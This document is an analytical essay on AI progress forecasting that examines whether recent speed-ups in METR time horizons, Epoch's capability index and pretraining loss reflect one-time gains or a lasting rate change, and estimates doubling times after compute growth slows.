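Companies at first used very little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than the total. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and a company raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that the share can at most double once more, and growth soon falls back to fourfold a year. If this rapid growth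 caused the speed-up, the speed-up should end when the share stops rising, leaving a level shift.

In 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that this catch-up was already almost complete for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. The commenter also thought that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would move the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 post that treated METR's enlarged task set as confirmation of a speed-up, allows for a larger gain. It estimates a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Two years at the faster pace would produce 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4. Time horizons would then be roughly ten times as long as on the old trend, a permanent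 lead of two years.

By November 2026, there was no sign of the slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the post's figure. The ECI record also kept its pace after Grok 4, rising by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This is strong evidence against a catch-up that ended in mid-2025, but not against one that ends in 2027. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on LessWrong, the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning now seems very high and may be impossible to double again.

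The two doubling times are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks in between. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, and the correction lowered time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the current pace.

The best test is a doubling time calculated only from models released in 2027 and measured on a single set of tasks. If the doubling time returned to seven months at the start of that year, horizons at the end of the year would be about a third as long as if they had doubled every 3.6 months. That gap of 1.6 doublings is about twice the change in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 when its public tasks are left out. A slowdown of that size should be visible within a year, but a smaller one would take longer to detect.

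### Anthropic's speed-up since late 2025

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 assessing how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence they had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

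The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval captures only part of the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3.

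The cause of the faster pace affects how long it can last. METR's rough guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That would be a feedback effect, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and it could persist. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation unrelated to AI assistance, but the company redacted that explanation.

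Whether the latest speed-up is a jump or a lasting rate change depends heavily on Mythos, a line of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. Its first version, Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026 and was far ahead of its predecessors. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

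That answer may not rule out a jump, because a company can put an unusually large amount of compute into one model without changing its average growth in compute. dprkay used METR's published graph to fit a trend that allows both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks later to give researchers time to make use of a new model. dprkay thinks METR's analysis refutes a jump with no change of slope, but that a jump with a smaller change of slope fits the data quite well.

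The two fits give more similar forecasts than their ratios suggest. METR's recent line rises by 29 points a year and dprkay's Mythos line by 27 to 29. They differ mainly in how fast Anthropic was improving before and how much of its gain came in a single step, so scores from 2027 could fit both. Training compute figures for each model would be more useful, because they would show whether Mythos Preview received an exceptional amount.

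New scores could still show whether the fast pace lasts. Dprkay's line for Anthropic's other models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line above it, so the two would soon cross if neither changed. One likely reason is distillation, which uses a large model's output to train a smaller one. The smaller models would then be catching up with Mythos, and their growth should slow as the gap closes. If both lines keep rising by 27 points a year or more through 2027, a lasting rate change becomes much more likely. Dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and that the whole pattern could be noise.

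### When a frontier series mixes companies

Anthropic's speed-up came about a year after the one in the ECI record. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into late 2026, suggests that both reflect the same event, which reached Anthropic later. OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in 2024, and its models then set most of the records, so the industry's trend was largely OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning for the 2024 change and AI coding agents for the 2025 change. Nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning could not explain both.

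A frontier series can obscure such a sequence. In an invented example, two companies start level. Company A improves by 1.0 unit a year for 2 years, then by 2.0 a year. Company B improves by 1.2 units a year for 4 years, then by 2.4 a year. B leads until A overtakes it after 2.5 years, and B regains the lead after 7. The frontier therefore grows by 1.2 units a year, then 2.0, then 2.4. An analyst who saw only the frontier would find a large acceleration at 2.5 years and a small one at 7, and would miss that each company had doubled its pace once, A at 2 years and B at 4.

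Epoch AI's published ECI scores allow a rough check for each company. Each rate in the table uses only the first and last models of its period, so it depends on two uncertain scores.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |
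| Google | PaLM 2-L (May 2023) to Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 13 | Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 16 |

The timing supports nostalgebraist. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models changed in late 2024, after a jump of almost 14 points between the August version of GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic's models improved steadily through that period and began improving faster a year later. Google's rate of improvement rose much less, so it is hard to identify an industry-wide break at a single date.

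The sizes of the speed-ups are far less certain. If Anthropic's later period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, its growth is 16 points a year instead of 22. OpenAI's earlier rate depends even more on the starting point. In the version of the index that runs to December 2025, starting from InstructGPT in January 2022 gives about 10 points a year instead of 2, although the score of such an old model is very uncertain. OpenAI's speed-up could be anything from 1.4-fold to sevenfold, so "each company doubled once" is only a rough summary.

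If reinforcement learning explains the speed-ups at both OpenAI and Anthropic, its effect has not yet proved temporary at either company. OpenAI's models have kept improving at the faster pace for well over a year since o1. However, each company can make the transition to reinforcement learning only once, so Anthropic's later speed-up would not be a sign that earlier AI progress is speeding up later progress.

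The ECI scores of OpenAI's next models could help show which explanation is right, because its researchers, like Anthropic's, rely heavily on AI agents. Dprkay cites company figures showing that an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage used $7,500 of model output a day in August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. If AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI's ECI trend should bend upwards a second time. If the cause was a late move to large-scale reinforcement learning, OpenAI's scores should keep rising at about 14 points a year.

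### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second bend does appear in another OpenAI series. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the main suspected cause of the 2024 speed-up, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

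Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a hinge (two straight lines that meet at a change in slope) to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At these rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the previous four years. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

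The slow period before the bend needs as much explanation as the fast one after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss was almost the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 from April 2026. A series of record scores would therefore be flat between those two models and put the bend later than February.

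gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI released a backlog of research all at once. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the pretraining problems were solved, OpenAI could also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. Gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

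Simple arithmetic shows what the backlog explanation requires. Suppose that, without the pretraining problems, the loss would have fallen by r a year, but for two years it fell by only 0.022. The backlog is then 2·(r − 0.022). If OpenAI cleared all of it in the nine months after February 2026, while also making normal progress, the total fall would be

0.75·r + 2·(r − 0.022) = 0.12

This gives r ≈ 0.06 a year. A two-year backlog can therefore explain the entire fall if OpenAI's normal pace is almost three times its measured pace before 2026. That is plausible for a company whose pretraining had stalled, and the bend would then be mostly a return to an earlier trend. The calculation counts accumulated computing power as part of the backlog.

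Measurement problems could also exaggerate the bend. Language models process text in units called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the later models would look worse than they are and the slope before 2026 would be too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

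Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, allows a partial comparison. It begins with the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model brought a sharp drop in loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

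This fits the idea that OpenAI's weak years make its bend look larger. But the backlog may not explain everything, since Anthropic's decline also seems to have become faster. The companies measured their losses on different data, so their slopes cannot be compared directly. The evidence for a bend at Anthropic depends partly on its latest model.

The two explanations of OpenAI's bend lead to different predictions for 2027. The loss should fall by about 0.06 over the year if the company has cleared its backlog, and by about 0.16 if the pace of 2026 continues. The difference of 0.1 is almost as large as the whole decline since February 2026, so testing another year of models on the same sample should be enough to tell which explanation is right. For Anthropic, the most useful data would be the losses of the next few models, which would show whether the November drop was an isolated step.

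### Why capability scores did not bend with the loss

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026, although a sharp improvement in pretraining should make models more capable. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that reasons productively for many thousands of tokens can score better on benchmarks even if its pretraining has hardly improved. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so they reflect progress in both pretraining and the use of long outputs, while pretraining loss reflects only the first.

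A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the idea that capability can improve with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI released them less than a year apart, while at the old pace of 6 points a year, the 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in the ECI and almost no change in loss.

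If this explanation is right, better reasoning may have driven the straight line in the ECI from 2024 until 2025, and better pretraining may have driven it in 2026. Each could be a temporary catch-up, while their sum looks like a lasting rate change, much as a series of level effects may have sustained American growth for decades. The steady pace since Grok 4 would then be weaker evidence against the one-time-gain argument than it first appears.

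The METR researchers present this only as a possible explanation. It requires some coincidence in timing, because the ECI would have stayed straight only if gains from longer reasoning slowed just as gains from pretraining arrived. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and computing power from reasoning to pretraining, but the published data do not show whether it did. The same pattern would arise if the loss on OpenAI's code were only weakly related to performance on the tasks in the indices.

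Retesting the models with a fixed limit on output tokens would help test METR's explanation. If it is right, scores under a tight limit should show a smaller speed-up in 2024 and a clearer one in 2026. WeirdML is a rough version of this test, because it restricts attempts and tools, though not reasoning. It showed no break when reasoning models arrived, so an upward bend among 2026 models would support the explanation.

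## What past surges can say about AI doubling times after spending growth slows

Once growth in AI spending slows, as it eventually must, the doubling time of AI capabilities could return to its old value, stay short, or become longer than before the surge. METR's time horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every 3.6, so their doubling time could return to about seven months, stay under four, or rise well above seven.

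AI's new doubling time could be longer than the old one because the old pace already depended on very fast growth in inputs. The computing power, or compute, used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In the earlier invented example, research input returned to its old growth rate after the surge. AI companies may not manage that, because their old rate was so high.

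### If progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues forecast how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms A. The growth rates then add up:

growth of Y = γ·(growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The growth of A follows the ideas production function, with compute for experiments as the only research input. In the long run, A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as that compute. If companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the equation becomes

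growth of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·(growth of research compute)

Until 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires a constant γ. If compute's growth rate halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too, so their doubling time doubles. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, each doubling of compute adds about 0.89 doublings to the time horizon.

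Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting their time horizons against training compute on log scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for Llama's small and large models being trained on the same amount of text. The Qwen time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the Llama ones came from a less careful version of METR's test. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

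The check tests only half of the theory. It shows what more training compute does when algorithms stay the same, but it cannot show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if compute for experiments grew more slowly. In the model, better algorithms account for about half of all progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. The delays would also be longer if γ declined as compute grew, which the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest. In that case, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

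AI has since progressed faster than these dates implied. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, about 2.6 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2027. It would do so in mid-2028 if the doubling time were seven months, and in late 2029 if it were 14 months. Reaching it as late as 2033 would now require a doubling time of more than two years. However, the earlier dates depended on the old seven-month trend, so the proportional link between compute and progress could still be right.

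### Chip sales slowed and progress sped up

Recent chip sales allow a rough test of that link. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.3 doublings, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If progress followed chip sales, time horizons should now take twice as long to double, but their doubling time has roughly halved. The ECI has not slowed either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though they note that this is one data point.

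Chip sales are a poor measure of research input, partly because companies do research with all the chips they own. If sales grow sixfold a year for a long time and then slow to 2.5-fold, the total stock of chips still grows 3.9-fold in the first year after the change, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. The real figures look similar. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts its growth in the most recent year at 2.6-fold.

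Li's headline figure measures how much work the chips can do when they run AI agents. It grew by 2.2 doublings in a year, while raw computing power grew by 1.4, because newer chips are better at running agents. The difference matters because reinforcement learning and AI research assistants both consist largely of running models.

Companies can also move chips from serving customers to research. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that leading companies could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That share can only rise so far, so the shift can only delay a slowdown. Outsiders know little about how far it has gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate their compute and includes a snapshot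 for Anthropic itself.

Delays in putting new chips to use explain less. Companies need time to install chips and train models on them, so some of the chips from 2023 contributed to models in 2024 and 2025. But a delay of about a year cannot easily explain why time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months at the end of 2026.

Better algorithms probably explain more. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that most of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used about five times as many in 2025. A reply in the thread points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

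This evidence does not refute Whitfill and colleagues, because in their model better algorithms also come from compute. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But some algorithmic gains may have their own limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Companies can filter the internet's text only so well, so the gains from data could run out unless AI-generated text extends the supply. Patel and Han see no particular reason why it wouldn't. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models.

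Whatever the causes, a forecaster who had applied the proportional rule to chip sales in early 2024 would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

### How far compute growth might slow

Chip sales show some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia, the largest supplier, had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

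Edelman and Ho expect a larger slowdown because bigger projects take longer. They estimate that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next therefore have to wait longer each time.

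OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Growth would then average 1.5-fold a year, with roughly half as many doublings per year as before. Under the proportional rule, the doubling time of AI capabilities would nearly double. The effect should be smaller than that, because each dollar also buys more computing power every year. Companies may also find ways to build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

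### How little a list of past surges proves

Earlier surges in other technologies seem to offer more direct evidence, because we already know what followed them. Suppose an analyst has a list of eight surges. Researchers have concluded that progress returned to its old rate after six of them and stayed at the faster rate after the other two. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all surges really end the same way and that the analyst wants to know which.

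If each verdict has an 80% chance of being right in either case, a verdict of "return" is 0.8/0.2, or four times, as likely if surges really end in a return. A verdict of "lasting" is four times as likely if they don't. The odds in favour of a return are

4⁶ / 4² = 256 to 1

Now suppose that selection has distorted the list. If analysts picked surges for fast progress that was partly luck, or dated the end of each surge by the slowdown, they will often see a return that did not happen. Let a "return" verdict be 60% likely even when the faster rate lasted. Each such verdict is then only 0.8/0.6 times as likely if surges end in a return, and the odds become

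(0.8/0.6)⁶ × (0.2/0.4)² = 1.4 to 1

An analyst who started at 50% would end at 58% instead of above 99%, with exactly the same eight verdicts.

Selection can also work the other way. If people remember surges because the technology later transformed an industry, a "return" verdict might be only 60% likely even when the old rate really came back. If it is still 20% likely when the faster rate lasted, six such verdicts out of eight would give odds of 182 to 1 in favor of a return, because the verdicts would have appeared despite the bias against them. The odds therefore depend more on how the surges were selected than on the verdicts.

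These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Several surges may share a war, a recession or a boom in computing, and researchers may have judged them with the same data and methods. If the eight cases contain as much information as four independent ones, the odds shrink to their square roots, so 256 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and 1.4 to 1 becomes 1.2 to 1.

Some surges probably end in a return and others don't, so it is more useful to estimate the share that do, s. Given the selection that favours "return" verdicts, the expected share of those verdicts is 0.6 + 0.2·s. Six of the eight verdicts are "return", or 75%, which gives a best estimate for s of 75% as well. But with eight cases, the observed share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Dividing by 0.2 raises this to 77 points for s, so the list is compatible with any share from none to all.

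### What carries over to AI

Even a perfect list of past surges would come from technologies whose research input grew much more slowly than AI's. If λ is 1, the half-life of the adjustment is about 17 years when input grows by 4% a year, but nine months when it grows 2.5-fold a year. A slowdown that took decades elsewhere could take a year or two in AI, so it makes more sense to compare surges by doublings of research input than by years.

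AI's speed-up has lasted for a little over two years, during which total computing capacity has doubled almost four times. If a single step up in research input in September 2024 had caused the speed-up, less than a tenth of the extra growth would now remain with λ = 1, and about a quarter with λ = 0.5. In this model, something must have kept adding to the pace, such as a growing share of compute for reinforcement learning or increasing help from AI in research.

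Help from AI is the most important difference from earlier surges, in which people did most of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's report suggests. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Research on algorithms needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

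The two numbers agree, but neither is very reliable. Cotra's number depends on METR's uncertain estimate, and the other is the staff's impression of their own work.

Cotra's argument also implies that the effect of a single boost to research would fade. To maintain the faster pace without faster growth in compute, AI has to speed up researchers by more every year. Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model in an appendix, which can be used to estimate how much more. With their values for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, because the staff still grows 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to make up for the loss. With hiring still at 1.6-fold, AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by a further 4.2 every year.

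That is less than AI may have achieved in the past year, if Cotra's tenfold estimate is right and the speed-up was small before late 2025. But AI would have to repeat it every year. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments.

The earlier formula for feedback shows how each outcome could arise. If we treat the time horizon as the technology and set λ and β to 1, long-run growth is n/(1 − θ). Here n is the growth of research input without feedback, and θ is the number of doublings that each doubling of the time horizon adds to that input. For the period before the surge, the table sets n to 1 and assumes no feedback, so θ is 0.

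| Period | Growth of input without feedback (n) | Feedback (θ) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1 | 0 | 7 months |
| Now | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 months |
| After the slowdown, no feedback | 0.5 | 0 | 14 months |
| After the slowdown, same feedback as now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 months |
| After the slowdown, stronger feedback | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 months |

If feedback stays at its present strength and compute growth halves, the doubling time returns to seven months. An analyst might conclude from the chart that AI's help with research had been temporary, although it would be as strong as before. The doubling time stays at 3.5 months only if feedback grows stronger as compute growth slows. If θ reaches 1, progress keeps accelerating even if compute grows slowly, which is the software-only singularity that Whitfill and colleagues exclude.

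Forecasters have recently underestimated this feedback. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumed AI would help less before then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated about 2 times. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

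### The case for using history anyway

A forecast that ignores history because of these differences and extends AI's current trend still relies on past data. It also assumes that the faster pace will last, which is the point in question.

The most useful historical evidence comes from two studies that did not select their cases for investment surges. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that new ideas take more and more research effort to find, and Pritchett and Summers found that fast national growth tends to fade. Both findings make it less likely that AI's faster pace will last by default.

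AI could break this pattern by speeding up AI research, but that research still has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It seems best to start with the historical pattern and adjust it for the evidence on this feedback.

### A forecast for the three outcomes

Suppose growth in the leading AI companies' research compute slows to half as many doublings a year as in 2024 to 2026, and stays at that rate. The forecast is for the doubling time of time horizons in the third year after the slowdown. If compute growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year and λ is 1, about two-thirds of the adjustment will be complete by then.

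A doubling time under 5 months counts as staying short, 5 to 10 months as a return to the old value, and over 10 months as longer than before. These limits are the midpoints, on a log scale, between 3.6 and 7 months and between 7 and 14 months. The weights in the table are judgements, and the chance of each outcome depends on how strong feedback is after the slowdown.

| Feedback from AI to research | Weight | Under 5 months | 5–10 months | Over 10 months |
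|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows stronger | 35% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Stays about the same | 35% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Is weak, and one-time gains caused most of the speed-up | 30% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| All cases | 100% | 35% | 40% | 25% |

Weak feedback gets a weight of only 30%, mainly because METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. The weight is still as high as 30% because that guess concerns one company and rests largely on redacted evidence, and because reinforcement learning and better pretraining could both have brought one-time gains. Stronger feedback and unchanged feedback get equal weights because AI's help with research has grown faster than forecasters expected, but a shortage of compute for experiments could keep it from growing much further.

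The overall result is sensitive to these weights. Someone who gives stronger feedback a weight of 60% and the other two cases 20% each would put the chance of a short doubling time at 52%, a return at 30% and a longer doubling time at 18%. The invented list of eight surges would matter much less, raising the chance of a return from 40% to 44% at odds of 1.2 to 1. An analyst who ignored selection and shared causes would use odds of 256 to 1 and get 99%.

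Weighted by these chances, growth averages about 2.1 doublings a year, a doubling time of just under six months. The spread matters more for planning than the average, because over three years, doubling times of 3.6 and 14 months lead to time horizons that differ by a factor of about 170.
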